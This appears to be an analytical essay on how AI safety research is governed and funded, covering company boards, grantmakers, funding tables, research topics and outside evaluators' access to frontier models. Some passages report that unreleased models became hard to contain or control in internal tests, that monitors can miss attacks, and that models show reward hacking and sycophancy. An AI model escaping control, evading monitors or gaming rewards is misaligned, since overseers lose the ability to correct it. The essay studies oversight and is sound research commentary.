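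The companies describe their structures more favourably. OpenAI claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Anthropic says its trust is designed to insulate the trustees from financial interest, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. Both are describing a design, and to show that it works, they would need to point to a decision that the foundation or the trust changed even though the change hurt the business.

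### What employees fear now

Anthropic and OpenAI may soon have to choose between profits and safety. In November 2026 Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were.

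Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, a small and probably unrepresentative share of those who work on these models. Their fears about what executives will do are also not evidence of what executives have done. So far both companies have held the models back. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

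The report shows that the people closest to the models do not fully trust the formal checks. Their fears also expose a gap in those checks, because the clearest power of OpenAI's safety committee is to halt a release, and the companies are debating whether to keep their best models for internal use. Those models could still do valuable work there, but they could also escape control. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

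In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped defeat the board. But if a board tried to stop an unsafe model today, many employees might side with the board, and their support could matter more than its legal powers.

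## Who pays for AI safety work, and what do they pay for?

Companies, philanthropists and governments pay for AI safety work, from mathematical research on controlling AI systems to courses for people who want to enter the field. The companies mostly pay their own staff. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, probably provides more than half of the grants that outside researchers receive, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The next big donors may be people and foundations whose wealth is in Anthropic and OpenAI shares. At least one funder already refuses such money to protect its independence.

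### What companies pay for

Some safety research also improves the product. A model that follows instructions more reliably does less harm and is more useful to customers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. A company has less reason to pay for research that customers would never notice, or that might show its whole approach to be unsafe.

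OpenAI, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, argues that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of compute, while outsiders are better suited to theory and to ideas that don't fit any company's plans. This division is sensible, but it also benefits OpenAI, because it leaves research on the most powerful models to the companies that build them. OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own safety research but gives no amount in the piece. It announces a $7.5 million gift to outside researchers, enough to buy about two hours of the company's research compute.

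Other companies give in kind. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers compute that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The compute will probably cost Nvidia less, since it makes the chips. Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models, has set aside $5 million for safety research but excludes start-ups that sell training data, as Mercor itself does. An older fund from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distributed most of its roughly $10 million in 2024 and 2025 and seems to be winding down.

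### A public fund with company money in it

OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs for research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and British, Canadian and Australian public bodies also contributed. The institute does not publish how much each gave, so the companies' combined share could be much larger than a fifth.

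The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after expert review. OpenAI says individual projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

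OpenAI also says that its money does not influence the selection and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals that reviewers have already vetted. The arrangement stops OpenAI from rejecting a project it dislikes, but it gives less protection over time, because a company that disliked the results could decline to fund the next round.

The United States government also pays for some outside research. Its AI Forge programme, which the defence research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation, offers American universities about $1.5 million per award for a year of work on interpretability, control and reliability.

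### Why Coefficient Giving is spending faster

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

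Coefficient gives two main reasons. First, many experts now expect AI that transforms society to arrive sooner than they once did, possibly within a few years, so research that starts late may finish too late. Second, Coefficient expects many new donors and wants to build organisations that can use their money well. A research group needs time to hire and plan, so money it receives today can be worth more than the same amount in two years.

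The second reason has little to do with the dangers of AI. Reid (2026) used it in November, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, to explain why Coefficient and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, were also speeding up their giving to global health. They have committed $4.5 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from 2026 to 2028. The $1 billion committed for 2026 is about as much as they plan to spend on AI safety that year.

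Coefficient has cut steps from its review to spend faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute he is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Quick decisions help researchers who fear they have only a few years, but leave fewer chances to catch a bad grant. Coefficient says it still expects to refuse many good proposals.

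Two of Coefficient's largest recent grants go to groups that outsiders rely on to understand AI companies. Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if the system is working against its users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, whose estimates of compute and capability lag underlie much of what outsiders know about both, will get $68 million over three. Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient. Its *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, about 96 percent of it from Coefficient. The list leaves out small gifts and income from paid work.

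### How much of the money comes from one funder?

Manifund, an online funding platform, publishes the widest survey of grants, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it last updated on 1 November. The survey covers organisations that give money away, so it leaves out most government budgets and AI companies' own safety teams. The table gives the survey's amounts in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the 2026 figure |
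|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Coefficient itself expects more than this |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; the foundation has described about 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that includes causes other than AI |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | A plan; Astralis had raised over 60 by August |
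| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Moskovitz supplies nearly half of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | No list of grants by 1 November |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | From private communications |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Partly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from 72 percent in 2025 (409 ÷ 566) to 54 percent in 2026 (1,000 ÷ 1,852). Its giving more than doubles, but the other funders' combined giving grows more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

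The fall in Coefficient's share is less certain than it looks, because much of the other funders' growth is only planned. If Longview only repeats its 2025 total, Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August, and the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has described, Coefficient's share would be about 64 percent. The 2025 share is also uncertain. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which cover a different range of work from the $351 million that Coefficient reports. Using the lower number would make the 2025 share 69 percent.

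The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, which makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. The table omits several donors, including Nvidia, Mercor and the Future of Life Institute, which listed about $7 million in grants for 2025.

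Counting organisations also hides how few people fund them. Moskovitz funds Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is the other main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has also given to Lightcone Commons. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can apply to another funder, where different people will judge the application, but some of the money may still come from Moskovitz.

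### What $160 million buys

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will receive $108 million, and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient is its only funder for now, and the two went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

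Resolution plans to use AI models to speed up theoretical research. For example, a researcher might try to prove that a training method makes a model answer truthfully under stated assumptions. An AI model can generate possible steps in the proof, and people or software can check each one. A proof could give more assurance than a higher score on an honesty test, since the model may only have learned to pass the test.

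The grant pays for researchers, access to AI models and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, and a small budget for Resolution to fund work elsewhere. Some of the money will probably go back to the frontier labs, because Resolution's plan depends on the most capable models. Resolution promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but says it won't match the shares that frontier labs offer. If Resolution spent nothing on compute, the first $108 million would pay 100 researchers for three years at $350,000 a year each, about what a junior research scientist earns at OpenAI or Anthropic.

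Resolution also says it will do "no large training runs". The whole $160 million would buy about 40 hours of OpenAI's research compute, which is too little to train a frontier model. Resolution can afford to prove results about alignment and test methods on smaller models, but it needs a company to try those methods on the largest ones. They may fail there for reasons that never appeared at smaller scales, and the company could also decline to use them.

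Having a single funder saves Resolution the time of seeking several, but leaves it vulnerable if that funder changes its mind. FAR.AI, another alignment research nonprofit, by contrast, has several funders. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that five principal supporters had helped it raise over $30 million in 2025, and argued that a mix of funders protects its independence and helps it survive changes in any one funder's plans. The five include Coefficient and the Frontier Model Forum's fund, so even this mix includes money from the field's dominant funder and the AI industry.

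Resolution hopes to add other funders once it has results. It mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the money that may follow Anthropic's listing. Both sources come from companies whose models Resolution needs to make safe.

### Money from AI companies' shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds work on curing diseases, on civil society and on what it calls AI resilience. The resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, the effects of AI on young people, and defences against biological and cyber attacks. In June 2026 the foundation said it was completing more than $130 million in grants under this programme. By 1 November it had not published the recipients, and safety researchers had no way to apply for a grant.

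The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about other grants than about its resilience grants. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes some of the projects that will receive more than $125 million for scientific data. The resilience grants may have taken longer to agree because the team behind them is, in the foundation's words, "still small". But until the foundation names the recipients, outsiders can't tell whether any of them study OpenAI's models or have criticized the company.

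Anthropic's shares could pay for far more. The November listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In October, Anthropic had promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if shareholders approved. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $75 billion, about 40 times what Manifund expects all the funders in its table to give in 2026. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The founders' pledges from their own shares would add about $95 billion at the lowest price in the offer.

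It is unclear how much of this will reach safety researchers. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic made the fund a wholly owned company because a company can give in more ways than a charity can, so the fund is not independent of Anthropic. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts.

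Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimates that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American giving to all causes if both companies list, which OpenAI has not yet done. If a twentieth of that money went to AI safety, it would come to $2 billion a year, more than the total in Manifund's table for 2026.

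Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Most of the money in Manifund's table depends less directly on their value, since Coefficient's main donors made their fortune elsewhere, but the warning applies to the money expected next. A serious accident could halve Anthropic's share price, and with it the value of unsold shares that donors had set aside for investigating accidents. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, but they might still feel loyal to the company that made them rich or want to stay on good terms with it.

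### How funders try to stay independent

Coefficient also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. Because it funds AI policy work too, critics could accuse it of backing policies that raise the value of its shares, so it gives the shares away. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the charity will receive the shares immediately, so by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

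The rule removes one reason to favour a company without limiting research much, since Coefficient can still fund any company it thinks useful. But the rule applies only by default, and a funder can have other reasons to favour a company. For example, Coefficient's staff might want a company they chose to succeed, even if a malaria charity gets the profit.

Epoch AI puts some of its savings into AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that they will rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. This may be prudent, but it gives Epoch AI, which publishes forecasts about the AI industry, a financial stake in the industry's growth. To protect its research, Epoch AI looks for full editorial control when it chooses partners and says it will disclose industry sponsorship.

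The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, has the strictest rule on donations of the funders Manifund describes. It refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, and none dominates. Its grantees can criticise Anthropic without worrying that an Anthropic employee helps pay their salary. But the rule also excludes much of the wealth created by Anthropic's listing, and Astralis's planned funding for 2026 is a tenth of Coefficient's. If the largest new fortunes in the field come from AI shares, funders with similar rules could grow and still provide a smaller proportion of AI safety funding.

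### Is money still the limit?

Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is now the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to run them. In September it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Resolution's grant fits this account, because part of the $52 million depends on its success in hiring. Funders are also paying to increase the supply of people. By November, BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants, totalling $5.7 million, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity.

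In 2026, the programme grantmaking.ai gave out $1 million to small projects. It received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The Alignment Project funded fewer than one applicant in thirteen, although its organisers may have judged many of the others too weak to fund at any budget. Some of the funding for newcomers also shrank. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026, leaving only about $0.9 million to start the fund that replaced it.

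Both accounts can be true. An established group that Coefficient trusts can raise more than it can quickly spend, while an unknown researcher who needs $30,000 may not find a grantmaker with time to read the proposal. Large grants take less of a grantmaker's time per dollar, but they make it harder for small applicants to get attention. More grantmakers would probably help small projects more than another billion dollars would.

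The shortage of people is also partly due to a lack of money. Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to pay more to compete for staff, but not even Resolution can offer the shares that make a job at Anthropic so valuable. Money still limits research on the largest models, too. The $1 billion that Coefficient plans to commit in 2026 would pay for about ten days of OpenAI's research compute, so researchers who need to train a frontier model still have to join a company or persuade one to work with them.

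## Does the source of money change which research gets done?

In AI safety research, companies concentrate on training and testing models before release, while universities publish more on bias, medicine and misinformation. Studies of thousands of papers show this difference, but they don't show that money caused it, since researchers also choose employers who share their interests. Companies' power over outside researchers is easier to document, because developers decide who may examine an unreleased model and have published some of their terms for access.

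### Four ways money could change research

A funder can influence research without dictating the results. The table lists four ways this could happen and the evidence that would show each.

| Route | How it could work | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Funders pay for some questions and ignore others | Researchers change topics when their funding changes, while similar researchers with steady funding do not |
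| Access to models and compute | A developer decides who may examine a model, how closely and for how long | Critics of the developer lose access more often than other researchers |
| Permission to publish | A company edits, delays or withholds findings | In a full list of finished studies, the unfavourable ones reach the public less often |
| Movement of staff | Researchers join companies, or hope to, and take up their interests | Researchers' topics shift after they move, and were not already shifting before |

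Existing grant programmes nearly provide a good test of the first route. For example, grantmaking.ai could fund only about a third of the projects its reviewers endorsed. Someone could follow all the endorsed applicants for a few years to see whether those without grants dropped their topics, found other funders or joined companies. The comparison would be imperfect because the reviewers probably funded the strongest projects first. Choosing among the endorsed projects by lottery would solve that problem.

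The studies of AI papers have no such comparison group. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out that the effects of an evaluator's independence are hard to study because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They built a simulation in which language models play companies, funders and regulators, but they use it only to suggest hypotheses.

### What companies and universities publish

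*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between company and university research. It examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six prominent American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each received credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

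Safety research made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. But the companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks. The study included 3,578 generative AI papers from universities and 1,527 from companies, so the table adds rates per 1,000 papers, calculated from those totals.

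| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University rate per 1,000 | Company rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
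| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors at twice the rate universities did, as one would expect if commercial interests guide the choice of topic, since customers notice these errors. The low rates for medicine and misinformation also fit this explanation. The rates for persuasion and flattery do not, because companies covered these subjects about as often as universities did, even though a company might prefer to avoid them. Both groups mostly neglected persuasion and flattery, and none of the papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Some of these counts are so small that a few more papers could change the comparison.

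The contrast between research on models before and after release is also weaker than it first appears. Strauss and colleagues looked more closely at the papers on testing and found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with models already in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

They offer two explanations for the overall pattern, commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk. They think this concern shaped company research first and later spread to centres at Berkeley and Stanford. The paper counts can't separate the two explanations. A researcher at Anthropic may study alignment because they fear losing control of future AI, and might have done the same at a university.

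### Older evidence of a narrowing field

Concern about companies narrowing AI research predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used software to sort AI preprints by topic, then measured how evenly papers were spread across topics and how different those topics were. Because the groups they compared were unequal in size, they drew repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each. Research involving companies covered a narrower range on every measure. Companies specialised in deep learning, advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while academics did more on health, ethics and law.

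In the same study, however, Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 individual organisations, taking into account how much each published. The difference between companies and other organisations was clearly distinguishable from zero in only five of 18 versions of the calculation. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford had some of the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft. The narrowness may therefore come partly from leading institutions pursuing the most promising method, whoever funds them. Deep learning did become the basis of today's language models, although that doesn't show that the neglected alternatives were worthless.

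*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) argues that companies now lead basic research that universities used to do, which may put unprofitable work that benefits the public at risk. In MIT Sloan's summary, Thompson says the research shows that academics are being "priced out". On this account, academics choose questions they can study with the chips they have, so their topics can change without companies persuading them.

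Direct company grants probably explain less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) traced funding through the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. The share with company funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 percent. These figures understate company funding, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders and company employees may have no grant to acknowledge.

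Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12 percent of the company-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with no funding. If researchers build on the papers they read most, companies could influence topics well beyond the work they fund. But companies may fund researchers who were already successful, and papers that used more compute may be cited more because their results are better.

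### What newer studies add

Safety research has grown quickly since the period those conference records cover. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking that of ethics. Silva attributes the rise of AI safety partly to political and monetary influence, but the study does not trace who funded the papers.

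Silva also found that only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race. The definitions explain part of this difference. Each paper received one label. "Ethics" covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and "safety" covered misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. A paper on a chatbot that insults Black users would probably be labeled ethics, even if its authors considered it safety research. The growth in safety papers is harder to explain this way, because the definitions did not change.

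Social media research is a useful parallel. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49 percent of the published research it examined. These ties were especially common in studies of how users share misinformation and rare in studies of how platforms work. That pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users' choices rather than its product's design. But the researchers say they can't show definitively that the funding redirected researchers' attention, since a company could produce the same pattern by supporting people who already studied users.

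*Brainrot* (2026) also argues that company incentives and industry's influence on universities help explain the neglect of AI addiction and deskilling (the loss of skills through reliance on AI). The paper says this list of causes rests heavily on its authors' own perception, so it is better evidence of what some researchers believe than of how funding affects research.

### Who pays for tests of frontier models?

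Outside groups that test frontier models depend on money from a few sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and known risks. It matched each test to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 tests, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about 166 by outside groups, or roughly two per card. The same outside groups appear in several companies' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test.

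The study finds that funding for these tests is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Researchers usually check this with a computer program that randomly reassigns the funding links among funders thousands of times, keeping the number of evaluators and links the same, and measures the concentration each time. If almost none of the random versions is as concentrated as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

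Ruling out chance shows little, because nobody expects funders to choose at random. A foundation that gives away $1 billion will support more groups than one that gives away $1 million, and both will tend to choose evaluators with a good record. The finding shows that outside testing depends on a few funders, but not that those funders changed any results.

The map also covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose and the tests that developers cite, so it misses any test a developer leaves out of its card. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used mildly frightening test results to their own advantage by choosing who gets access and which findings go into the cards. The count also gives an automated test the same weight as weeks of work by specialists, so the 68 percent figure does not measure how much of the total effort is internal.

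Companies usually choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The paper compares this to the "issuer-pays" model, which it says has failed before. In credit rating, for example, the company that sells a bond pays the agency that rates it. An agency that gives harsh ratings risks losing customers, even if nobody asks it to change a rating.

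Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that an evaluator would not depend on the company it tests. A voluntary fund would still depend on the companies' willingness to refill it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is funded through a separate trust that Meta has to keep topping up.

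### Why project grants suit testing teams poorly

Philanthropic grants can free evaluators from relying on developers' fees, but many last for only one project. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force. The team is testing whether AI models manipulate people, so that the EU's AI Office has measures it can use when it gains enforcement powers. A short grant suits that deadline, but testing the models that developers release after the six months will need new funding.

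Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators need the freedom to publish, the ability to run and repeat their tests, and an organisation that lasts long enough to keep assessing new models. The paper therefore recommends lasting institutions, with compute and model access that evaluators control, over temporary credits. It treats philanthropic grants as giving evaluators more control than a provider's credits, because the provider can withdraw credits at will.

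The evidence comes from twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tests about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and the public record does not show that the Kenyan team ran any of the models. If a new model had come out the next month, the Kenyans might have had to ask another institute to run their tests on it.

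In these cases, teams that designed their tests but did not control the compute or model access had partial independence at most. This conclusion rests on a small sample of public documents, and Kenya may have agreed to specialise in writing tests. The study also does not compare teams on short grants with permanently funded ones. Still, the practical argument for long-term funding is strong, because an evaluator's main job is to repeat tests on each new model, and a grant for a single project doesn't cover that.

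### What access changes

Even an evaluator with permanent funding can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. An evaluator with the same access as a customer can check whether a model explains how to make a poison, but needs to see how the company works to find out whether staff can switch off the safeguards on an internal version.

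For a long time, developers promised little outside testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for promising outside tests only if the company itself judges that a release needs deeper testing. Even then, OpenAI promised them only "when available and feasible".

Anthropic and OpenAI went much further in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

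In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A redaction can protect the public or the company. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitoring system misses one kind of cyberattack. Publishing the exact method would help attackers, so the company has a good reason to remove it. If the company also removed the monitor's failure rate, readers couldn't judge how serious the problem was. The assessor could reduce this risk by stating how many passages the company removed and whether the remaining text still supports the conclusions.

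Delaying a report matters most before a model's release. A report published a month after launch can still help customers and regulators, but it is too late to help outsiders object to the launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, not impose one, but an assessor that wants its access renewed may find the request hard to refuse. Comparing how often critical and favourable assessors keep their access could test for this, but the agreements are only weeks old, so there is almost no data yet.

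METR is part of both companies' arrangements, which fits the finding that a few outside groups serve several developers. This lets METR compare how two companies handle the same problem. But a dispute with METR, or the loss of a few of its staff, could weaken outside scrutiny at both.

The published terms are still an improvement on private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for outside audits. These contributors are also among the few people likely to know how such arrangements work in practice.

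### Research that never appears

Companies also decide which of their own findings to publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Another likely cause is that DeepMind, once a pure research lab, now also builds Google's Gemini models, and people who work on a product have less time to write papers.

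Unpublished research complicates every comparison of research topics across funders. If a company found that its chatbot made some users dependent on it and kept the study private, a count of papers would show no company research on dependence. The public would also lack the findings if nobody had studied dependence. More grants could fill that gap, but only disclosure could reveal a study that a company had already finished.

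The same problem can affect academics who work with company data. Strauss and colleagues say that partnerships between companies and universities typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. They call companies' reluctance to share detailed records economically rational, because the records could reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. This explains why a company might withhold findings, but doesn't show how often any company has done so.

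### When researchers change employers

Companies can influence academic research through hiring, without any grant or contract. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A student who expects to apply to OpenAI has a reason to choose a thesis topic that OpenAI values, even if a public grant pays for the degree.

Houssard compared papers and their published code from academic, company and mixed teams. Purely academic papers still made up most of the sample and differed markedly from those with company authors. Mixed teams chose questions and methods closer to those of companies, and both their papers and their code attracted more attention. This is consistent with company researchers influencing their academic partners, but companies may also choose partners who already work as they do. Houssard did not follow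 individuals before and after they started collaborating.

A more direct conflict of interest arises when people move between evaluation organizations and developers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it now. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. Cooling-off periods would reduce the conflict but make it harder for small evaluation organizations to hire people with recent experience of frontier models.

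### The case for research inside companies

Some safety problems appear only in the most capable models. Researchers can't use a weak model to test how well monitors would catch a stronger one that spent hours trying to evade them. For example, outsiders with only public models could not have discovered that the unreleased models Mills reported on were hard to contain.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of some company research, but the paper stresses the value of companies' skilled researchers and data on how millions of people use their products. One participant thought the safety community was prejudiced against traditional academic work. Another, a policy manager at a nonprofit, funds student fellowships because universities offer ethical oversight and more neutral research.

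Company papers are not generally worse or less original. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of later work. Companies have also published research on their own models' flaws. Anthropic, for example, has studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Fixing these flaws improves the product, so this work is only moderate evidence that a company would publish findings that hurt its sales.

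Philanthropists steer research too. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* asked for proposals that included tests of agents' abilities relevant to global catastrophes. Someone who wanted to test whether an AI system rejects older job applicants would probably have needed another funder. Because Coefficient dominates this kind of funding, its preferences can affect the field more than those of most companies.

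Researchers who criticise company priorities also have funders. The Omidyar Network, which backed the petition over OpenAI's conversion, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues. Other researchers can repeat the study's paper counts, so its funding does not make them wrong. But readers who distrust Anthropic's research because of who paid for it should be equally careful with this study.

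Some people object to paying for more tests at all. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations leave the public to prove that a system is dangerous. It says companies should instead have to stop unless they can show that the system is safe. On this view, better funding for evaluators could make continued development look more acceptable. Counting papers can't settle this dispute, because it is about what safety research should be for.

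The need for frontier models is a strong reason to do some research inside companies, but it does little to justify letting companies control that research. For example, METR's staff can study Anthropic's internal systems without giving Anthropic a veto over their report. If this arrangement works, it will weaken the claim that only a developer's own employees can do such research. It will be less useful for experiments that require training a new frontier model.

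### What companies have little reason to do

Companies have little reason to release training checkpoints, because these could reveal how they train their models and would bring in no direct revenue. Nonprofits can publish them on a modest budget, as EleutherAI did with Pythia and Ai2 did with Olmicro, and these models are small enough for a university to run.

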